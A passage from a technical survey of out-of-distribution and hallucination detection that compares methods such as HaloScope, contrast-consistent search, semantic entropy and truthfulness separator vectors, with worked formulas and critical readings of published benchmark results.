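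Most of the ImageNet figures above also come from easy outliers. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) calls the four sets "far" outliers and adds "near" ones, whose categories are much closer to ImageNet's. The difference matters for stream-based methods such as OODD, which was tested on ordinary image classifiers instead of CLIP. With CIFAR-100, OODD has an FPR95 of 24.74% on far outliers, compared with 50.74% for the best competitor. On near outliers its FPR95 is 56.98%, slightly worse than the 55.07% of an older method. OODD stores the most unusual images it sees, and these are seldom near outliers.

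Few of these methods deal with covariate shift, where familiar things appear in a new form. *CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim et al., 2025) adapts CLIP to it. Such adaptation usually makes the model more confident in its own guesses, which can reinforce wrong ones until most images end up in a few categories. *CLIPTTA* instead uses a loss closer to CLIP's original training, and adds a second loss for streams that also contain new categories. *T-QPM* (2026) trains for covariate shift and new categories together, and adds a term that keeps the model's confidence stable over time, since roads, seasons and driving habits change from year to year.

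### Text

For language models, the simplest detector needs no training either. A developer runs the reference set through a pretrained model, stores the embeddings, and rejects a new input if its embedding is too far from them. Uppaal, Hu and Li argued in 2023 that fine-tuning isn't necessary for this, and the title of their paper calls pretrained language models "near perfect" at out-of-domain detection. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on known categories preserves the information that separates them and discards the rest, including whatever would mark a new input as different.

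Out-of-domain inputs are the easiest to detect, however. If a bank's assistant gets a question about knee pain, the question's embedding will be far from that of any question about accounts. A question about a type of loan that the bank doesn't offer will be close to many of them, although the assistant should probably decline to answer it. Covariate shift, such as a change of language, causes the opposite mistake, because it can move a question's embedding away from the familiar ones even when the assistant should answer it.

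A further problem with general-purpose assistants is that they have no fixed list of categories. A model trained on much of the internet has seen something about almost every topic, so "a category it never learned" rarely describes its failures well. The developer can still define what a particular service is for and collect a matching reference set. Otherwise, it is more useful to ask whether the answer is true or the prompt is harmful, and researchers who use unlabelled data with language models have mostly worked on those two problems.

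### Which methods have been tried on large models

The methods that train on a log of deployment data and the methods that adapt CLIP have developed largely apart.

| Method | Networks in published tests |
|---|---|
| WOODS | Wide ResNet-40-2; ResNet-18, -34 and -50 |
| SCONE | Wide ResNet-40-2; ResNet-34 |
| SCONE's follow-up with human labels | Wide ResNet-40-2; ResNet-50 |
| SAL | Wide ResNet-40-2; ResNet-18 and -34 |
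| LoD | Wide ResNet-40-2 |
| Medix | Wide ResNet-40-2; ResNet-34 and -50 |
| OODD | ResNet-18 and -50; CLIP |
| AdaNeg, TTL | CLIP |
| *HaloScope* | large language models |

The first six tests use only image classifiers. The largest, ResNet-50, has about 25 million weights, far fewer than a current language model. Even CLIP is five years old, and *Beyond Raw Similarity*, from November 2026, still uses the same version as Ye and colleagues.

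In the first group, Medix's test uses the most data. Abbas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 ImageNet categories as ordinary data. With house numbers as outliers, FPR95 was 0.00% for Medix and 0.01% for WOODS, so the test was too easy to separate them. With textures as outliers, WOODS was ahead by about two percentage points. The experiment shows that training on a log still works with 1,000 categories and full-size images, but it doesn't show that this works on a large pretrained model.

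On textures, WOODS and Medix both kept FPR95 below 8%, far better than TTL's 26.39% on the same pair of datasets. The set-ups differ a lot, because WOODS and Medix had labelled ImageNet images and a log that, if Abbas and colleagues kept their usual setting, was half textures, while TTL had only category names and the stream. Still, a developer with a fixed list of categories and plenty of labelled images shouldn't assume that switching to CLIP will give a better detector. Labelled data helps CLIP too. When Ye and colleagues replaced MCM in TTL with FA, which tunes CLIP's descriptions on labelled images, the average FPR95 fell from 12.46% to 5.88%.

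SAL's filter needs a predicted category and the gradient of one layer, and nothing in it requires a small network. CLIP can provide both when given a list of class names. Running the filter on CLIP, with a separate set of test images, would be a quick way to find out whether the two lines of work can be combined.

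## Detecting hallucinations from a model's own unlabelled answers

Deploying a language model yields questions paired with the model's own answers, some of which are false. *HaloScope*, by Du, Xiao and Li, trains a detector on these pairs using the same score, split and train routine as SAL. It needs no reference set or outside source of facts, and only one answer per question, whereas many other methods generate about ten and compare them.

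### From an answer to a score

1. Join each logged question to the model's answer and run the combined text through the model.
2. At one chosen layer, take the embedding of the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). Each token's embedding can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last one can reflect the whole question and answer. In LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion weights, it consists of 4,096 numbers.
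3. Subtract the average embedding of the whole log from each one. Call the result $f_i$.
4. Find the top singular vector $v_1$ of these centred embeddings, then the best direction perpendicular to it, $v_2$, and so on up to $v_k$.
5. Give each answer the filtering score

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2,$$

where the singular value $\sigma_j$ is the square root of the total squared projection of all answers onto $v_j$.

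6. Treat answers that score above a threshold $T$ as candidate false answers and all the others as candidate true answers.
7. Train a small two-layer classifier to tell the two groups apart from their embeddings.

A new answer goes through steps 1 and 2 and then through the classifier, which gives it a truthfulness score between 0 and 1.

In a simple example with two-dimensional centred embeddings, eight true answers lie at (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), four at each point, and two false answers lie at (4, 0). The squared projections onto the horizontal axis sum to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40, and those onto the vertical axis sum to 8 × 0.25 = 2, so the top singular vector is horizontal. With $k = 1$, the weight $\sigma_1$ multiplies every score equally and can be left out. The true answers then score 1 and the false ones 16, so any threshold between 1 and 16 separates them.

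The weights start to matter when $k$ is larger. With $k = 2$ and no weights, a false answer scores only 12.8 times as high as a true one, because the vertical positions of the true answers now add to their scores. Weighting the horizontal direction by about 6.3 and the vertical one by about 1.4 raises the ratio to about 15.

SAL leaves inputs below the threshold out of training, but HaloScope has no labelled ordinary data, so it has to use its low-scoring answers as examples of true answers. Any false answer that the filter misses therefore gets the wrong label. If the filter's mistakes were random, the classifier could still learn the right ranking, as long as false answers made up a larger share of the high-scoring group than of the low-scoring one. This condition depends on π, the share of false answers in the log.

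### Why most of the answers have to be true

Suppose the embeddings of true answers cluster around one point and those of false answers around another, a distance $D$ away. The log's average lies on the line between the two points, at a distance $\pi D$ from the true cluster and $(1-\pi)D$ from the false one. After centring, these are the clusters' distances from zero. If the top singular vector lies along that line, the scores have the ratio

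$$\frac{\text{score of a typical false answer}}{\text{score of a typical true answer}} = \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2.$$

In the example, $D$ is 5 and π is 0.2, so the distances are 1 and 4 and the ratio of their squares is 16. This ratio falls quickly as false answers become more common, and when π is above 0.5, the true answers get the higher scores.

| π | Score ratio, false to true | AUROC of the score |
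|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 6% |

The AUROC column assumes bell-shaped clusters whose centres are three standard deviations apart in every row. If we knew which end of the line was false, we could therefore reach an AUROC of 98% throughout. The score's AUROC is lower because squaring discards the sign, so the score measures only how far an answer lies from the average.

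When false answers are rare, the direction that separates them from true answers is harder to find. The gap $D$ between the clusters adds $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$ per answer to the sum of squares along the line. If answers also vary in some unrelated way, such as by topic, with standard deviation $s$, the top singular vector lines up with the gap only if $D$ is larger than about $s/\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$. That threshold is $2s$ when $\pi$ is 0.5, $3.3s$ when it is 0.1 and $10s$ when it is 0.01. The direction is therefore easiest to find when $\pi$ is 0.5, where the score is useless.

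Du, Xiao and Li's definition allows π to be any value up to 1, but they add that it can be moderately small in practice, "when most of the generations remain truthful". In their *HaloScope* slides, they argue that the centred true answers lie closer to zero, so the first direction points to the hallucinations. Both steps hold only if false answers are the minority. The published procedure doesn't check this or reverse the score if they are the majority, and the paper doesn't report π for any of its datasets. The assumption is reasonable when a good model answers everyday questions, but it is less safe for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, because a small model may well get most of them wrong.

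A developer with some labelled answers can easily detect a reversal. If the score's AUROC on those answers is 21%, reversing the score gives 79%. When π is near 0.5, neither direction works.

SAL doesn't have this problem because it measures distance from the average of a reference set, so ordinary inputs stay near zero whatever the value of π. Here, the reference set would be answers that someone has checked and found true. Subtracting their average in step 3 would put the true cluster at zero and the false one at $D$. With 60 checked answers, the average would be off by about an eighth of a standard deviation along any one direction.

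The checked answers should come from the model itself. Du, Xiao and Li trained CCS, a rival detector, separately on human-written answers and on the model's own. Training on the model's own answers gave the higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons.

For the same reason, it is better not to run the filter separately on a topic where the model is usually wrong, such as events after its training data ends. Most answers on that topic are false, but false answers may still be a minority of the whole log. Pooling topics helps only if false answers on different topics lie in roughly the same direction from the true ones.

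### What training the classifier adds

Du, Xiao and Li also tried using the filtering score directly on new answers, without training a classifier. The full method, which includes the classifier, did better on all four of their datasets with LLaMA-2-7B.

An answer's training label depends only on whether its score is above the threshold, and the score depends only on the answer's embedding. The classifier receives the same embedding, so if it fitted its labels perfectly, it would reproduce the filter. Any gain over the filter must come from fitting the labels imperfectly.

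The two-cluster model suggests how that could help. In an example with 1,000 answers, π is 0.1, the clusters are three standard deviations apart, and the filter selects every answer more than two standard deviations from zero. It selects about 86 answers on the false cluster's side, 76 of which are false, and 40 on the opposite side, all of which are true. A classifier that learns only the most common pattern among these candidates will treat the first side as false and ignore the second, which corrects the filter's 40 mistakes. At a π of 0.4, the same threshold selects 168 false answers on one side and 127 true ones on the other, so no single pattern dominates.

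Training on TruthfulQA was short enough to favour simple patterns. The 512 unlabelled answers fit into one batch, so 50 passes through the data make only 50 updates to a classifier with about 4 million weights.

The choice of filter matters more than the training step. Du, Xiao and Li replaced their score in steps 5 and 6 with three rival scores and trained the same classifier on the resulting groups. The AUROCs on TruthfulQA were between 57.38% and 69.13%, compared with 78.64% with their own score. On both datasets tested, training improved on each rival score by 1.2 to 4.4 points, a useful gain but too small to make up for a bad filter. SAL's experiments with weaker filters supported the same conclusion.

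### Results on the original models

The main experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and OPT-6.7B (released in 2022). For each dataset, Du, Xiao and Li set aside a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, and treated the model's answers to the rest as the unlabelled log. They counted an answer as true if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. The table gives AUROCs for their detector and the best rival.

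| Dataset | Questions | HaloScope, LLaMA-2-7B | Best rival | HaloScope, OPT-6.7B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 78.64% | 67.95% | 73.17% | 63.91% |
| TriviaQA | trivia, with no source text | 77.40% | 75.96% | 72.36% | 71.49% |
| CoQA | conversation about a passage | 76.42% | 74.70% | 77.64% | 71.23% |
| TydiQA-GP | single questions about a passage | 94.04% | 80.38% | 80.98% | 75.28% |

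HaloScope scores highest in all of these comparisons, but on TriviaQA its lead is less than 1.5 points with either model. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B, the same kind of classifier trained with a label for every answer reached an AUROC of 81.04%, only 2.4 points higher than HaloScope. HaloScope also led on two other tasks with LLaMA-2-7B. On sentences from generated articles, its AUROC was 79.37%, compared with 76.79% for the best of three competing methods. On summaries, it was 75.84%, compared with 71.36% for the best competing method.

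An AUROC of 78.64% is far below the image results in earlier sections. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to an FPR95 of about 70%, against SAL's 1.88%. In a log of 1,000 answers with π at 0.1, a detector that accepts 95% of the true answers would then flag 75 answers, 30 of them false. The TydiQA-GP figure is much better and corresponds to an FPR95 of about 29% under the same assumption.

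The TruthfulQA figures are also noisy. The test set has only about 204 answers, so an AUROC near 79% has a standard error of about 3 points. A second random split of the questions gave 76.39%. When Du, Xiao and Li reduced the number of unlabelled answers, the AUROC was 73.34% with 100 answers, 76.09% with 200, 73.00% with 400 and 75.50% with 500. Adding the last 12 answers raised it by 3.1 points, which is hard to explain except by chance. The lead of 10.69 points over the best rival is probably real, but the true gap to full labelling could be larger or smaller than the measured 2.4 points.

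The experiment suggests that the method can work with little data, since 100 unlabelled answers gave 73%. The method did better on TruthfulQA with larger models from the same two families, reaching 80.37% for LLaMA-2-13B and 82.41% for OPT-13B.

### Layers, directions and embedding locations

Detection works best with embeddings from the network's middle layers. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, AUROC rose until about layers 8 to 14 and then fell. Du, Xiao and Li suggest that early layers are still gathering context, while the last ones specialise in predicting the next word and become overconfident.

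The embedding can come from three places within a layer: the attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens; the feed-forward step, which then processes each token separately; and the layer's output, which adds the result to the layer's input. The table shows AUROCs for each location and for two changes to the score. The full method uses the layer output for LLaMA-2-7B and the feed-forward output for OPT-6.7B.

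| Version | LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2-7B, TydiQA-GP | OPT-6.7B, TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7B, TydiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.64% | 94.04% | 73.17% | 80.98% |
| Layer output | 78.64% | 94.04% | 68.95% | 75.72% |
| Attention output | 75.63% | 92.85% | 69.84% | 73.47% |
| Feed-forward output | 76.06% | 93.33% | 73.17% | 80.98% |
| No singular-value weights | 77.24% | 90.26% | 71.72% | 80.18% |
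| Scores summed over all layers | 65.82% | 87.62% | 62.98% | 70.03% |

Summing the scores over all layers lowers performance the most, because most layers separate true and false answers poorly and add noise. A developer who doesn't know which layer is best therefore can't avoid choosing by using all of them. Dropping the weights lowers performance by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

The best location differs between the two models, and Du, Xiao and Li write that they based the main results on this comparison. The comparison uses the same test results that appear in the main table, so they seem to have chosen the location using the test answers. With OPT-6.7B, the best location scores 4 to 5 points higher than the layer output, and the published figures for that model are probably a little too high as a result.

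They varied $k$ from 1 to 10 and found that a moderate value worked best. This is consistent with answers in the log being unusual for more than one reason. Suppose 10% of answers are false and lie 5 units from the true ones, and another 5% are refusals ("I can't help with that") and lie 10 units away in a perpendicular direction. The refusals contribute about twice as much to the sum of squares, so the top singular vector points roughly towards them, and a filter with $k = 1$ would pick out the refusals and miss the false answers. With $k = 2$, a false answer scores roughly 30 times as high as a true one, but refusals score even higher, so the classifier would learn to call them false too. Removing refusals from the log before step 3 would avoid this.

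### Reruns on newer models

Later papers have run HaloScope as a baseline on models from 2024 and 2025. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the original experiment, with the same data split and a shared researcher, Du. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested HaloScope on one of the same models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 16 detectors and 17 datasets that covers question answering, code, mathematics and the use of software tools.

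The table compares HaloScope's AUROC with that of SAPLMA, a classifier that learns from the model's embeddings with a label for every training answer.

| Rerun by | Model | HaloScope, TruthfulQA | Full labels, TruthfulQA | HaloScope, TriviaQA | Full labels, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 83.7% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.3% | 81.7% | 73.4% | 82.0% |
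| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.4% | – | 70.7% | – |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 91.7% |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 85.7% | 59.4% | 85.4% |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 56.1% | 75.1% | 54.0% | 86.6% |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 81.1% | 57.0% | 87.1% |

Results from Park and colleagues suggest that HaloScope carries over to newer models, but unevenly. On TruthfulQA it is level with full labelling for Qwen-2.5-7B and 7.6 points behind for Llama-3.1-8B. On NQ Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, HaloScope reached only 62.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. Full labelling reached 62.8%, so the limit was what a classifier could learn from the embeddings, not the missing labels.

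The two HaloScope reruns on Qwen-2.5-7B differ by 8 points on TruthfulQA. For eight of the ten detectors that both papers ran, the two TruthfulQA scores are within 0.1 points, so the test seems to have been the same and the difference probably comes from how each group set up HaloScope. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report results for a 7-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, a size that Meta never released. Six of their nine TruthfulQA scores for rival detectors on that model are within 0.1 points of those that Du, Xiao and Li published for LLaMA-2-7B, so those results are not evidence about a newer model.

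The *OpenHalDet* results are much worse. HaloScope averaged 58.5% with Qwen3-8B and 57.9% with Qwen3-14B across all 17 datasets. Perplexity, which needs no training and measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, averaged 64.8% and 68.6%.

Some of this gap comes from how the benchmark implements the method. By default, it averages the last-layer embeddings of all the answer's tokens instead of using the last token's embedding from a middle layer. Late layers had already performed worse in the original experiments. The benchmark's version also leaves out the singular-value weights and replaces the two-layer classifier with logistic regression, which can only learn a linear boundary.

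On the other hand, this version uses far more labels. It uses those of the whole training set, 60% of the data, to choose $k$, the threshold and whether high or low scores should count as false, but it still stays close to chance on many datasets. SAPLMA also reads the last layer by default and does well, so that layer contains information about truth. That information apparently doesn't lie along the directions in which the answers vary most, which are the only ones the score can use.

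There are two reasons to be cautious about the benchmark's tables. First, nine of HaloScope's 17 scores are identical to two decimal places for Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests a copying error, so at least one model's figures are unreliable. Second, none of the AUROCs is below 50%, although many detectors are close to guessing and should sometimes fall below it by chance. The evaluation code probably replaces any AUROC below 50% with 100% minus that value. If so, the tables can't show whether HaloScope's score ever reversed because most of a model's answers were false.

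### What the 100 labelled answers do

Du, Xiao and Li's method uses labels, although they write that it "does not rely on any manual annotation". They choose the layer, $k$ and the threshold $T$ by testing settings on 100 validation answers labelled true or false. In the benchmark, these labels come from an automatic comparison with reference answers. A developer has no reference answers for real traffic, so someone has to check 100 answers by hand.

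Labelling 100 answers takes little work, but 100 is a small number for choosing between 3,200 settings (32 layers, ten values of $k$ and ten thresholds). The AUROC of each setting has a standard error of about 5 points if half of the answers are false, and about 8 points if only ten are. Some mediocre settings will therefore look excellent by luck. This doesn't directly affect the published AUROCs, which come from separate test answers, but the method may choose a worse layer than it could have. Restricting the search to the middle third of the layers would remove many of the bad settings.

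When false answers are rare, 100 random answers may contain too few of them to compare settings. A developer could then set the threshold as SAL does, using only answers already confirmed to be true.

The labelled answers also show whether the minority assumption holds. If 40 or fewer of 100 random answers are false, π is almost certainly below 0.5. Park and colleagues' detector estimates the shares of true and false answers from 32 to 64 labelled examples instead of assuming that most answers are true.

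A developer who has labels, though, can also train on them directly. Du, Xiao and Li don't report how a classifier trained on the 100 validation answers alone would do. Park and colleagues ran a similar test with a detector that learns a small adjustment to the model's embeddings. Trained on 32 labelled answers and no unlabelled ones, it reached 80.9% on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, ten points more than HaloScope reached with 512 unlabelled answers. Both methods used the same 100 validation answers to choose their settings. A developer who has already checked 100 answers should therefore try training on some of them before relying on HaloScope's unlabelled split.

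## Other ways to detect hallucinations with few or no labels

HaloScope estimates which logged answers are false from how far their embeddings lie from the average. Other methods instead use information such as how a model represents a claim and its negation, whether its repeated answers agree, a few dozen human labels, or false answers that another model was asked to write.

### A claim and its negation

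Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. The developer completes each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and takes the embedding of each version. Subtracting the average "Yes" embedding from all the "Yes" versions, and likewise for "No", removes most of the difference that the last word makes. A probe, which is a small linear classifier, then turns the two embeddings into probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ that each version is true. Training needs no labels and minimises

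$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big).$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Always outputting 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises that. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 for the first pair. To check a logged answer, a developer would add a question such as "Is this answer correct?" and apply the probe to the embeddings of both replies.

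Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

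The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues try both readings on the test data and report the better one, which a developer can't do without labels. For a probe that is right 71% of the time, about 25 labelled questions would be enough to choose the correct reading with 99% confidence.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested this with film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to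 the end of each prompt, every unsupervised method's accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

Real logs contain opinions, though not randomly inserted words like "banana". When the prompt included a character called Alice who thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the last word matched her opinion. A user who writes "I'm fairly sure it was 1932, right?" could have the same effect on a detector.

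They also found that CCS agrees closely with a much simpler method, which takes the top singular vector of the differences between the "Yes" and "No" embeddings. So the consistency loss probably adds little, and CCS shares HaloScope's weakness of following whatever varies most.

One approach is to remove the distracting features first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the embedding pairs into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from the pairs in it. If the clusters correspond to the words "Banana" and "Shed", those words no longer separate the questions. But if truth were the most prominent feature, this step would remove it.

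Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and related methods with more realistic distractions. Adding a character who agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly all methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. They tried cluster normalisation on only some of the tests, and concluded that it didn't change their overall findings.

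Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets, but a deployment log won't be balanced. If every logged answer is true, then every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the truth signal along with the effect of the last word. A few false answers restore some of the signal, but it stays weak, as it does for HaloScope when π is small. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. However, it did no worse than usual when all of them were incorrect, which this argument doesn't explain.

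Negating half of the claims would balance the log, but a probe could then learn to detect the word "not" instead of truth. At a π of 0.1, such a probe would agree with the truth 90% of the time without distinguishing the original false answers from the true ones.

Label-free methods don't have to use embeddings. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a logically consistent set of true/false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. This method reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0% for CCS with its best layer and direction. However, it depends on truth being the easiest pattern to find, and a similar method that needs less compute, tested by Canavan and colleagues, was also vulnerable to distractions.

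### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that doesn't know a fact will often give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that are also arbitrary. The developer samples several answers to the same question, often ten, and groups those that mean the same thing, using a model that judges whether one text implies another. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the semantic entropy is

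$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a town's library opened. If eight answers mean 1932, one means 1930 and one means 1935, the entropy over these groups is 0.64. If the answers instead form groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 1.42, and the answer is more suspect. Grouping by meaning matters because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are different strings. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over exact strings would be 2.30 in both cases.

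The method misses misconceptions the model has learned, because the model repeats the same wrong answer every time and the entropy is zero. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) note that uncertainty-based detectors often fail this way when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

Sampling and comparing several answers also takes a lot of compute. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much as generating one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 further checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reduce the number of answers needed for the same performance by 41% on average. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a module that avoids the comparisons by counting how often each word of an answer occurs across all the samples and treating answers with many rare words as suspect.

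Developers can also save money by generating the extra answers only once, on deployment data. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) computes the semantic entropy for a set of questions, labels each one "high" or "low", and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict that label from the model's embeddings. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. It can also use the embedding from just before the answer begins, so a service could decline to answer a question instead of checking the reply afterwards.

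The evidence for semantic entropy is mixed. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it consistently beat confidence measures based on word probabilities in the original tests. Results from the *OpenHalDet* benchmark, which Li, Fang and colleagues ran on newer models, suggest the opposite. The table shows the average AUROC over the benchmark's question-answering datasets. Self-evaluation asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "False". MIND classifies embeddings and is trained without human labels.

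| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 55.5% | 58.2% | 61.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| Semantic entropy probe | 81.0% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Perplexity | 76.0% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| Self-evaluation | 71.6% | 76.9% | 73.9% |
| MIND | 77.5% | 75.4% | 78.3% |
| SAPLMA (every answer labelled) | 81.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% |

Perplexity and self-evaluation, which need neither training nor extra answers, both beat semantic entropy with all three models. The benchmark used only five samples per question, and five answers can produce only seven different entropy values if each counts equally. This probably explains some of the gap, but a simpler check of whether the answers agree reached 72.9% on Llama-3.1-8B with five samples.

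The probe's results are harder to interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 18.5 points higher than the entropy it is supposed to imitate, and almost the same as the classifier with full labels. A student can outperform a noisy teacher, much as SAL's classifier outperforms its own filter, but a gain this large makes it worth checking whether the benchmark's version of the probe was trained with truth labels.

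### A few labels and many unlabelled answers

Park and colleagues train a detector on a few dozen labelled answers, supplemented with unlabelled ones. The detector learns a Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), a list of about 4,000 numbers that changes how the model represents a finished answer. Training uses 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other three datasets. Like HaloScope, the method also needs 100 labelled validation answers, which brings the total to 132 or 164 labels.

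After the model has written an answer, the method runs the question and answer through it again and adds the vector, multiplied by a strength λ, to the embedding of every token at one layer. The remaining layers then process the altered embeddings. The method takes the last token's embedding from the final layer, scales it to length 1 to get $r$, and compares it with two prototypes, which are typical directions $\mu_c$ for true and false answers:

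$$p(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot r}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\kappa\,\mu_{c'}\cdot r}}.$$

If κ is 10 and an answer has a similarity of 0.6 to the "true" prototype and 0.5 to the "false" one, it has a 73% chance of being true. Training adjusts the vector, and updates the prototypes along with it, until the labelled answers fall near the correct prototype. The model's own weights don't change, and removing the vector restores its normal behaviour.

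In the second stage, the method assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled answers by optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets at the lowest total cost. For $M$ answers it solves

$$\min_Q\ -\sum_{m,c}Q_{mc}\log P_{mc}-\epsilon H(Q),$$

where $P$ contains the first stage's probabilities, each divided by $M$, $Q$ contains the new labels in the same form and $H(Q)$ is an entropy term that keeps the labels slightly soft. Each answer's row of $Q$ must add up to $1/M$, and each column must add up to that label's share among the labelled examples. Suppose the first stage rates five of ten answers as probably false, but only 30% of the labelled answers were false. There is then room for three false answers, so the label goes mainly to the three most suspicious ones.

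The method keeps the 128 answers whose new label agrees best with the first stage's probabilities, adds them to the labelled set and trains again. These labels were correct for 95.3% of the answers on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers, prototypes only | 52.2% | 50.8% | 54.1% | 50.8% |
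| Labelled answers with the vector | 80.9% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 71.2% |
| The same plus 128 unlabelled answers | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 76.1% |
| Every answer labelled | 85.5% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 78.0% |

The unlabelled answers add between 3.2 and 4.9 points, or between half and three quarters of what full labelling would add. The vector matters far more, because without it the detector is close to guessing and unlabelled answers don't help. The form of the adjustment seems less important. Park and colleagues also used their procedure to train LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small number of extra weights, and got 83.6% on TruthfulQA.

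The method's weak point is that it estimates π, the share of false answers, from the labelled examples. With 32 random examples and a π of 0.3, that estimate has a standard error of 8 points. At a π of 0.01, about 72% of such samples would contain no false answers. A developer who deliberately collects false answers to fill the set should estimate π from a separate random sample, because the set's proportions are no longer representative. Selecting only the most confident labels adds to the problem when false answers are rare, because the 128 selected answers could almost all be true.

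Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple, easily labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks. Because the probe never trains on the log, the rarity of failures there doesn't affect it. On Llama 3.1 70B, it separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 87%, while no method trained on a log of at least 99% safe commands exceeded 75%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 67%. Adding the CCS loss to training on these labels helped in some tests but not reliably.

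### False answers on request

PALE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues, avoids both labelling and waiting for mistakes. For each question, it prompts a strong language model to write a true answer and, separately, a false one, and a further prompt filters out poor examples. In the main experiments, Claude wrote both. The method then runs these answers through the monitored model, collects their embeddings, and describes the true and false groups by their averages and their spread along the main directions. A new answer gets the score

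$$\delta = d_{\text{false}}-d_{\text{true}},$$

where each $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a group relative to the group's spread in that direction. An answer at distance 2 from the false group and 5 from the true one scores −3. Low scores should therefore mean "false", although the paper prints the opposite rule.

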